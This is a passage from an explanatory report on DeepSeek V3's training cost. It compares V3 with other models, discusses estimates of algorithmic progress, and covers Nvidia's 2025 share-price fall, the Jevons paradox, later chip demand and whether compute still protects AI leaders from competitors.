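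It is less certain how much of the saving came from the mixture of experts. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate V3's overall gain over Llama at about 11 times, but warn that differences in chips and other techniques confuse the comparison. They put more trust in an older experiment, in which a mixture of experts trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same computation per token. They also cite a smaller DeepSeek model that matched a dense one with 40% of the computation, a gain of 2.5 times. If the mixture of experts alone gave a gain of 2.5 to 7 times, other differences account for a further factor of 1.7 to 4.6.

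Better training data is probably one of them. Qwen2.5 72B is a dense model with less than a fifth of Llama's parameters, yet in DeepSeek's tests its base version beat Llama on MATH and MMLU. It was much worse at predicting varied text, so these exam scores may reflect the choice of training material more than general ability. V3 came close to Llama on text prediction too, which makes its saving more convincing.

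Meta wrote that it had chosen a dense model over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". The factor of 11 therefore compares V3 with a model that did not use one of the main ways to save computation. It does not show how V3 compared with the most efficient models at companies that kept their figures private.

### Why GPT-4 is a poor comparison

News reports more often compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4, citing Sam Altman's 2023 remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. That is about 18 times V3's $5.576 million, but the two amounts are hardly comparable.

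OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and most likely trained it on A100s, which have about a third of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Part of the difference in cost is therefore due to Nvidia's newer chips. Altman also didn't say which costs his figure included or how OpenAI valued its chips. Cottier and colleagues used the amortised-cost method, including energy, and estimated that GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million. The same method gives about $3.5 million for V3, which lowers the ratio from 18 to 11.

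The comparison with GPT-4 also leaves out quality, which makes DeepSeek's saving look too small. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so the saving at equal quality must have been larger than the ratio of their costs.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared V3 with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train it.

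Amodei's argument depends on how fast the cost of a given level of ability falls. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. Most of these improvements are small, raising efficiency by a factor of perhaps 1.2, but some double it and a few increase it tenfold. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that by 2025 the yearly gain was about fourfold, including better hardware and more efficient use of it.

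At that rate, a model that cost $50 million to train would cost about $12.5 million to match a year later. Amodei then judged V3 to be worse than the leading US models by about a factor of two, meaning that a model of V3's quality should have cost only half of that to train:

$50 million ÷ 4 ÷ 2 = $6.25 million

That is close to V3's $5.576 million. The $50 million is an illustration, but Amodei concluded from Anthropic's real figure that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". In his view, DeepSeek had done excellent engineering, and the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to reach the expected cost.

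Two steps in this argument favour Amodei's conclusion. One is the factor of two for quality, which he judged rather than calculated. Without it, V3 would have been ahead of the trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. DeepSeek's test results don't establish what the factor should be, since each model was well ahead on some tests.

Amodei also allowed for about a year of progress between the models, although he put the gap at 7 to 10 months. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in 7 to 10 months. Matching a $50 million model would then cost $16 million to $22 million, or $8 million to $11 million with the discount for quality. V3 cost less than either range. If Sonnet cost $30 million, however, the discounted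 range is $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and V3 was on trend.

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. He led a competitor, and his essay argued for stricter export controls, which would have been harder to justify if V3 had been an unexpected breakthrough. Nobody outside Anthropic can check Sonnet's cost or whether that figure covers the same work as DeepSeek's. But Amodei also called V3 a real innovation and accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure at face value.

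### The case that DeepSeek was ahead

The comparison with Llama is the best evidence that V3 beat the trend. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 1.8 in five months, but V3 needed between a tenth and a twelfth of Llama's computation. Interconnects judged V3 "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison to peer models". Those peers probably included some models whose developers had published no training figures.

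Patel and colleagues agreed with parts of both views. They thought falling costs were normal, noted that GPT-4o, which V3 beat on many tests, was already seven months old, and expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025. But they wrote that DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and ability, with methods that leading US laboratories had not yet achieved. They did not consider training with 8-bit numbers new, because those laboratories had been doing it for some time.

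V3's training efficiency can be far ahead of Llama's and still close to the cost trend when compared with Claude's if Anthropic was already much more efficient than Meta. The calculations above support that explanation, but they depend on Amodei's account of Anthropic's costs.

### How fast costs were falling

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training computation needed for a fixed level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the required computation halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The uncertainty range is about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly gives 2 to 6 times.

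More recent estimates of the rate of progress are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale, and its main estimate is 6 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a line to only the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

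These rates lead to very different expectations for V3. The table shows what it should cost to match a $50 million model after various delays.

| Yearly gain | After 7 months | After 10 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $26.3 million | $20.0 million | $16.7 million |
| 4 times (Amodei) | $22.3 million | $15.7 million | $12.5 million |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | $13.1 million | $7.3 million | $5.0 million |
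| 60 times (MIRI) | $4.6 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |

If the yearly gain was 3 or 4 times, V3 was well ahead of the trend unless it was a clearly worse model. At 10 times a year, it was slightly ahead or about level, and at 60 times it was behind. Amodei's conclusion could therefore be right even if his rate was too low, but current estimates of the rate are too imprecise to confirm it.

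Using any such trend to judge one company is also a problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that the statistical model behind the older estimate assumes all developers are equally efficient at any given time, but the comparison is meant to find out whether DeepSeek was more efficient than its rivals. A critic whom Epoch AI cites says this assumption may also have made measured progress look up to nine times too fast.

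### Gains that depend on scale

The gain of 2.7 times a year compounds to roughly 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more computation the models needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the tested improvements gave a gain of 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

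They then compared the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, with the older LSTM at increasing sizes. The transformer was more efficient, and its advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extending the curves to the size of typical leading models in 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text, two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

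This means that a large developer can gain far more from a new method than a small one, and that a measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense transformers, because its advantage over those stays at a factor of two. V3's position likewise depends on whether one compares it with Llama, Claude or GPT-4.

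Epoch AI points out that the study's largest extrapolations reach about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and that it did not test better data or post-training directly. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for much of the progress, and gives V3 as an example. V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make it about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The designs of the two models do not seem different enough to explain that.

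Distillation can also make an efficiency gain look larger than it is, because researchers usually count only the computation used to train the student model. Part of V3's advantage in mathematics came from distilling an R1-series model.

Sanderson and colleagues list mixture of experts among the methods that work best at large scale, above about 10²³ operations. V3's training run was more than 30 times that size, so a university laboratory that copied the design for a tiny model should not expect to save as much as DeepSeek did. Gundlach and colleagues, however, treat the design as a constant twofold gain, so researchers disagree about whether its benefit depends on scale.

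The link between progress and scale may also not be permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. In a long shortage of computing power, they might look instead for methods that improve small runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and V3 and concluded that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow such discoveries dramatically. This finding is compatible with the results on scale, because developers might discover a method with few chips but need many to get its full benefit.

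### Training cost, running cost and price

A model's training cost is a one-off expense, its running cost grows with every answer, and its price is what the company decides to charge. The three often fall together, but a drop in one doesn't prove a drop in another.

Training costs can rise while running costs fall. V4-Pro took far more computation to pre-train than V3, but it is much cheaper to run on long texts than V3.2.

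Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold across the industry between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a breakdown of similar price falls that attributes about 1.3 times a year to cheaper hardware and about 3 times to better algorithms. Multiplied together, these give 3.9 times a year, very close to Amodei's guess. But the breakdown concerns the price of using models, so the agreement only indirectly supports a claim about training.

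Price also reflects competition and strategy. Patel and colleagues suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at cost to win customers. They noted that Google charged even less for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and doubted that Google was giving up profit. If they were right, Google had the higher margin despite its lower price, and neither price was a guide to what the models had cost to train.

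Even a company that wants to recover its training costs can do so at almost any price if it sells enough tokens. The table shows how much it would have to add to its price per million tokens to recover them.

| Tokens sold | To recover $6 million | To recover $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | $0.60 | $6.00 |
| 100 trillion | $0.06 | $0.60 |
| 1,000 trillion | $0.006 | $0.06 |

A company can therefore charge the same for each use of a model that cost $60 million as for one that cost $6 million if customers use the first ten times as much. It may also decide not to recover the cost at all, since it has already spent the money by the time it sets a price.

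A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer if it writes more tokens. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and writes 20,000 tokens to solve a problem, while another costs $3 per million and writes 4,000. The first answer costs 2 cents and the second 1.2 cents. This matters most for reasoning models such as R1.

DeepSeek priced R1 more than 90% below OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, and by September 2026 it had raised its prices. The increase made its models more expensive to use but did not change what DeepSeek had already spent on training them.

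## Nvidia's share-price fall and claims about chip demand

DeepSeek published V3's cost in late December 2024 and released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost close to $600 billion in market value, a loss that NBC DFW reported as the biggest ever for a US company. Many investors had concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue in autumn 2026 was more than two and a half times its level in spring 2025.

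### From the V3 paper to 27 January 2025

V3's cost was public in the weeks before Nvidia's share price fell. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, recalls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it a "joke of a budget". But few people outside the field noticed, and even R1 took a week to get their attention. DeepSeek released R1 on a US public holiday, and US markets then traded for four days before the big fall. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of the broader public reaction to 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart.

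The table shows how some shares and indices moved that Monday. The figures come from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Newser's *Chinese AI Competitor Tanks Tech Stocks* (2025), and two Morningstar articles, *AI Stock Rout* and *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*.

| Share or index | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
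| Broadcom | AI and networking chips | −17.4% |
| ASML | machines for making chips | −7% |
| Vistra | electricity | over −28% |
| GE Vernova | power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | −20.8% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | retail and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | social media | +1.9% |
| Apple | phones and computers | +3.3% |
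| S&P 500 | large US companies | −1.5% |

Companies that supply data centres lost the most. Vistra sells electricity and has no AI model that could lose customers to DeepSeek, so its fall makes most sense if investors expected fewer or smaller data centres. Shares in Meta and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips and would save money if AI needed fewer, rose slightly. Investors were therefore not selling everything connected with AI. Alphabet and Microsoft don't fit this pattern, since they are also large buyers and their shares fell.

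### Did the cost figure cause the fall?

Share prices usually respond quickly to public information, so a number that had been public for a month probably did not cause the fall by itself. Several other things changed in late January.

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. Taboga lists R1's price as $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for o1-preview. If that price was anywhere near DeepSeek's costs, R1 needed far fewer chips for each answer, which mattered to Nvidia apart from the cost of training. Anyone could judge the model's quality by using the app. News stories that week attributed V3's training cost to R1, so many investors probably first saw the figure as the cost of a model that could match o1.

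Nvidia's shares were also expensive. They had gained 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*, which together amounts to a ninefold rise. McKenna noted that investors had long wondered whether AI spending was a bubble. A high share price depends on profits many years ahead, so a small change in expected growth can move it a long way. A textbook formula shows how far, if profits grow at a constant rate for ever:

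value of a share = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors require a 10% return and expect 7% growth, the share is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 6.4%, it is worth about 28 times, or 17% less. Nvidia's growth was much faster and less steady than this, but the example shows that a slightly less optimistic forecast was enough to lower the share price, even if investors did not expect chip sales to collapse.

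Companies were also reporting their quarterly earnings, and a new US president had taken office on 20 January. In the same week, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Milwaukee Independent reports that the fortune of Oracle's Larry Ellison jumped on that announcement and fell by $27.6 billion in the sell-off, so some of the losses on 27 January only reversed gains from a few days earlier.

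The cost figure probably contributed to the fall. Taboga cites market commentary from the time that linked the fall to claims of unusually efficient training, and investors needed some number to turn a claim of lower costs into a forecast. But R1's quality, its low price, the app's success and the wider publicity for the cost figure all came within a week. Nobody has separated their effects, and that probably can't be done from share prices alone.

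### The event studies

An event study measures a share's abnormal return, which is the difference between its return around an event and the return one would normally expect given how the rest of the market moved. Taboga's figures are plain price changes, not abnormal returns, and he warns that they do not measure the effect of R1's release.

Yue Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary draft from Singapore Management University, calculated abnormal returns for US companies over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. Zhao classified companies as highly exposed to generative AI if the transcripts of their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls contained words related to it, and the rest as less exposed. The main sample left out AI developers and their hardware suppliers because the study was about companies that might use AI.

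The 733 highly exposed companies did about 1.2% better than the others. Zhao estimates this gain at roughly $200 billion, about a third of what Nvidia lost on 27 January. The difference did not reverse over the following month, and Zhao found no similar difference in the six trading days before the release. In a separate sample of AI developers and hardware suppliers, the average abnormal return was −4.6%.

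These results fit the idea that investors expected AI to become cheaper, which would help its users and hurt its suppliers, but they do not show that the $5.576 million figure was the reason. Zhao attributes the gains to a free model that companies could run on their own machines, and finds larger gains among companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect. A company would get those benefits however much DeepSeek had spent on training. The supplier sample is also mixed, since it includes Apple, which rose on 27 January, along with Nvidia and whole industries of computer and electronics makers.

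New AI models do not normally hurt AI shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 release dates for models from five developers and found that shares with high exposure to AI did better on average around those dates than shares with low exposure. The study lists 27 January 2025 as the day the market recognised R1, separately from the model's release a week earlier. Nvidia's fall that day was therefore unusual, which suggests that investors saw R1 as more than another good model.

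### From cheaper training to fewer chips

The pessimistic argument about chips has four premises:

1. DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.
2. Other developers are much less efficient, and can copy DeepSeek's methods.
3. Training such models takes up a large part of the world's AI chips.
4. Developers will use the savings to buy fewer chips, rather than to train better models or serve more people.

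If all four are true, demand for chips should fall.

The $6 million covers only the final run, so a developer that adopts DeepSeek's methods still needs chips for experiments.

DeepSeek had published its methods, so other laboratories could copy them, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to adopt any improvement almost immediately. But the largest customers may not have had much to gain. V3 was far more efficient than Meta's Llama 3.1, but Anthropic may already have been nearly as efficient as DeepSeek. A company that was already that efficient had no reason to cancel its chip orders after reading the V3 paper.

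The claim about training's share of chips is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025 for all purposes. OpenAI's final training runs took roughly a tenth of its development compute in 2024. If that proportion still held, final runs used less than 1.5% of the world total. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power together probably used under half of the world total. Much of the rest went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, and to models for images, biology and robotics. Even if final runs had taken 10% of all chips, reducing the chips they needed to a tenth would have freed only 9% of the total.

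Investors could reply that R1 was also cheap to run, and running models takes many more chips than final training runs do. This argument is better, but it depends just as much on the last premise. Patel and colleagues relay Amodei's objection to that premise, which is that better models are worth so much that developers quickly put any savings into building larger ones. If a company sets its computing budget first and then trains the best model it can, greater efficiency improves the model without changing the chip order.

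In a more modest version of the pessimistic argument, chip sales keep growing but more slowly than analysts had forecast. That would have been enough to justify a lower share price. This version is harder to test because it requires comparing later sales with investors' January 2025 forecasts, not just with earlier sales.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. Analysts applied the same reasoning to AI chips within days of the fall in Nvidia's share price. Gizchina reported that analysts at the investment firm Cantor predicted that demand for computing would rise and recommended buying the shares.

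The arithmetic is simple:

chips needed = amount of AI work × chips per unit of work

Greater efficiency reduces the number of chips needed per question, so total chip demand rises only if the number of questions grows by a larger factor. Suppose a company needs 100 chips to answer a million questions a day, and a new model cuts the chips needed per question to a fifth. The company would then need only 20 chips for the same million questions, and it would need more than 100 only if it had to answer more than five million questions a day.

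| Situation | Questions a day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 100 |
| New model, demand unchanged | 1 million | 20 |
| New model, demand triples | 3 million | 60 |
| New model, demand grows eightfold | 8 million | 160 |

The company needs 40 fewer chips if demand triples, but 60 more if it grows eightfold. The number of chips stays the same if demand grows fivefold. This is harder to see in percentages, because an 80% fall in chips per question is offset only by a 400% rise in questions.

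Elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. It is above one if a 1% price cut raises demand by more than 1%. If the company lowers its price by the same percentage as its chip use per question, total chip use rises when elasticity is above one. If elasticity also stays constant, the tripling in the table corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7 and the eightfold rise to about 1.3.

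The arithmetic doesn't determine which of these will happen, so the paradox is a claim about how buyers behave in a particular market. The answer can differ between products and change as prices fall. Someone who already uses AI to summarise every email has no use for a second set of summaries. A company may also keep the savings as profit instead of lowering its price, or even raise its price, as DeepSeek did in 2026. If most of a project's cost is staff time, cheaper computing will barely change the total cost or the customer's plans.

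Patel and colleagues thought people were making too much of the paradox, but they considered it closer to the truth than the idea of a chip glut. They reported that H100 and H200 prices already showed "tangible effects" from DeepSeek's models. They wrote this four days after Nvidia's share price fell, when it was too early to distinguish a lasting rise in demand from a rush to try R1.

### What happened to chip demand

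Later figures show that the forecast of falling demand was wrong. The table compares the latest quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The revenue figures are from Nvidia, and the capital expenditure figures are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, total revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 103% |
| Nvidia, data-centre revenue | about $51 billion | $107.6 billion | 110% |
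| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | about $114 billion | over $210 billion | 84% |

In the quarter that ended in April 2025, just after the fall, Nvidia's total revenue was $44 billion. It expects about $130 billion in the quarter after the one in the table. That quarter is a week longer than usual, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing to China. The four cloud companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times their total for 2024. That includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

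Nvidia's figures call for some caution because news reports said in November 2026 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible problems in the company's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. But the cloud companies' own published accounts also show strong growth in spending.

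The news sent Nvidia's shares down 14% on 20 November, their steepest one-day fall since January 2025. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) puts the loss in market value since the October peak at about $2.7 trillion. Three days before the 14% fall, Nvidia had reported that its revenue had doubled. A share price can therefore drop sharply while chip sales are growing rapidly, which is one more reason not to treat the January 2025 fall as a measure of demand.

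Chip rents have risen too. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. By mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, V3's GPU-hours would cost $7.6 million instead of $5.576 million. The H100 is old by industry standards, and one would normally expect its rent to fall as better chips arrive. One such chip, the B200, had an implied rent of $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

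If Nvidia had sold more chips only because factories could make more of them, the price of renting chips should have fallen. Instead, rents rose along with the number of chips, so customers must have wanted more computing at any given price. However, the cloud companies are buying partly for demand they expect in future years. If they have guessed wrong, some of these chips could end up surplus.

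### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Taboga calls the growth "Jevons paradox in practice". He points to OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Its weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as much. Even if the computation needed per token had fallen by 90%, the total for that traffic would have grown about elevenfold. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, though, and some of its growth may have come from customers who previously bought from developers directly.

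The paradox predicts that use will rise after costs fall, but other causes would also raise use. Models became much better, especially at writing software and working through long tasks. Reasoning models and agents also use more tokens per task. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the tight chip supply and higher rents in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of that year, and both companies could use their new revenue and funding to rent more chips. Their customers were paying some of the highest prices on the market, so cheap AI can't fully explain the rise in use.

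Efficiency can even hold chip use below what it would otherwise have been while total use grows. Suppose better models alone would have raised the amount of AI work fivefold. Models also become four times cheaper to run, and the lower price doubles demand, so the work grows tenfold. With a quarter of the chips per unit of work, the world needs 2.5 times as many chips as before, instead of the five times it would have needed without the efficiency gain. Someone looking only at sales figures would see rapid growth after a large fall in cost and call it the Jevons paradox, although efficiency had halved the demand for chips.

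Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much customers increase their use when the price falls and the quality stays the same, which cannot be worked out from total sales. The timing does not support the efficiency explanation either. Epoch AI describes the cloud companies' capital expenditure as growing at a fairly steady 70% a year, with no obvious jump that could be credited to DeepSeek. But developers were already making models more efficient before V3, so steady growth does not rule out an effect from efficiency.

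### The response to V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and the first share-price moves were mostly among Chinese companies. Gordon reported that day that shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong. DeepSeek had worked with Huawei so that V4 would run on those chips. Shares in two of DeepSeek's competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell by more than 9%. Gordon was writing when US trading had barely begun and gave no figure for Nvidia. He thought V4 might affect markets less than its predecessor had.

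Any of several differences from R1 could explain the calmer response to V4. V4 was still cheap. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. But the discount was smaller than for R1, which had cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview. DeepSeek also estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best US models, and its paper did not feature a training cost. By then, investors had watched chip sales grow for more than a year after R1. Chips were so scarce that DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's price only once Huawei could make more of them.

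Taboga found that when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, exactly as it had in January 2025, but the losses were distributed differently. Nvidia fell 4.6%, while MiniMax fell 17.1% and Z.ai 35.1%. K3 was close to the best US models in ability, but it cost $15 per million output tokens and came with no claim of unusually cheap training. Taboga concludes that investors saw K3 as a new competitor for other developers, whereas R1 had made them doubt how many chips AI would need. This is weak support for the view that R1's apparent cheapness hurt Nvidia in 2025, because in July 2026 chip shares were already falling for other reasons and the war between the US and Iran had flared up again. The comparison also does not separate the effect of cheap training from that of cheap use.

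## Whether compute still keeps competitors out

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 doubted that AI would need so many chips. A related claim was that the companies with the most chips had lost their advantage over smaller rivals. People in the industry call this advantage a compute moat, the supposed protection a company gets from having more computing power than its rivals can afford.

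In late January 2025, Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, wrote on X that DeepSeek had overtaken ChatGPT in the app store with "no NVIDIA supercomputers or $100M needed", and that AI models had become commodities. Salesforce builds products on other companies' models, so it gains if models become cheap and interchangeable. Andrej Karpathy had called V3's cost a "joke of a budget", but he wrote in the same post that developers of leading models still needed large clusters of chips and had to avoid wasting them.

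Matching the AI leaders can mean equalling a model that already exists, building the best model before anyone else, or running a service for hundreds of millions of people, and these have very different costs. The argument that computing power no longer keeps competitors out overlooks these differences. It holds that DeepSeek matched the leading models for $5.6 million, which a great many companies can raise. The research left out of that figure is a smaller problem for the argument, because even $58 million, the top of the illustrative range for V3's development compute, is within reach of many companies.

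### Matching, leading and serving

A company that wants to match last year's best model has a fixed target and knows that someone has already reached it. V3 did this when it beat GPT-4o, then seven months old, on many tests. The cost of a final training run gives a rough minimum for what such a company would spend on computing if it already knew exactly what to do.

A company that wants to lead also has to pay for the ideas that fail. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its development compute in 2024, so the price of a final run is a poor guide to the cost of being first to develop a leading model.

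The cost of V3's final training run does not indicate how much it costs to serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between development and serving around a billion users. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, so serving each user cost about $8. At that rate, a company with 100 million users would spend $800 million a year serving them, more than 140 times the cost of V3's final run. If its models cost a tenth as much to run, it would still spend $80 million a year.

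Matching and leading also drift apart over time. Suppose the leading model costs $100 million to train. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year, and Amodei guessed that the cost of matching a given model fell fourfold a year. At those rates, final runs would cost:

| Year | Training the leading model | Matching the previous year's leading model |
|---|---|---|
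| 1 | $100 million | – |
| 2 | $240 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $576 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $1,382 million | $144 million |

The follower stays a year behind the leader and always pays about a tenth as much. But its spending grows just as fast as the leader's, and by the fourth year following costs more than leading did in the first. A price like V3's therefore soon stops being enough to stay a year behind, even as the cost of a model of V3's quality keeps falling.

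### The case for cheap catching up

Followers can avoid much of the leaders' spending. Developers publish many of their methods, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Knowing that something can be done also helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1, one of these models, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

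In a hypothetical example, a leading developer tests 20 ideas at $5 million each, finds two that work, and spends $20 million on the final run, for a total of $120 million. A follower that knows which two worked can test only those and train the same model for $30 million.

A company that is content to be a few months behind may not need to train anything. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under a licence that lets anyone download it and use it commercially (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best downloadable models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. A newcomer that uses such a model pays to run it, but the developer has already paid to train it.

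Distillation is the most powerful of these shortcuts. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, which is less than 0.03% of the text in V3's pre-training. How much pre-training distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Qwen models that learned from R1 matched models with roughly hundreds of times more pre-training on competition mathematics, but only several times more on graduate-level science. The evidence for savings in broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

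If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their development compute. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, with 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially when the estimates are so uncertain. The companies also sell different products, which affects how much research they need.

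The share of compute spending that goes to experiments is an imperfect test of how cheap it is to catch up. If Z.ai's $216 million of development compute had been enough to reproduce, a year later, what OpenAI built with about $5 billion, catching up would have been very cheap, even if both companies had spent the same share on experiments. Measuring the saving would require knowing what each company spent to reach the same level of ability.

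### Why followers still pay

A more efficient training method narrows the gap between leaders and followers only if it helps followers more. If a leader has ten times a follower's computing power and both learn to train twice as efficiently, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. Epoch AI bases its argument that compute is a lasting barrier on this point. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and it has the same access to DeepSeek's papers as they do.

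Researchers also move in both directions, and the leading companies pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the US companies pay about twice as much.

Small companies might make up for having less compute by inventing better methods. They have a reason to try risky ideas, since a failed run costs them less than it costs a company with runs many times larger. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some of the best ideas, like the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of chips, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

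Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, followers rarely understand a method that well. MiniMax and Z.ai still had to spend heavily on experiments, whatever they copied.

Distillation also has limits. Smaller student models lose more of the original model's ability. On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, its 7-billion-parameter student 55.5%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Students may also do well on particular tests and worse elsewhere. A company that wants a model to reason across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

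Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably makes a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller without closing it, and that the other shortcuts favour followers much less. It says this is a judgement based on limited evidence, and it does not rule out a breakthrough that lets a smaller company overtake the leaders.

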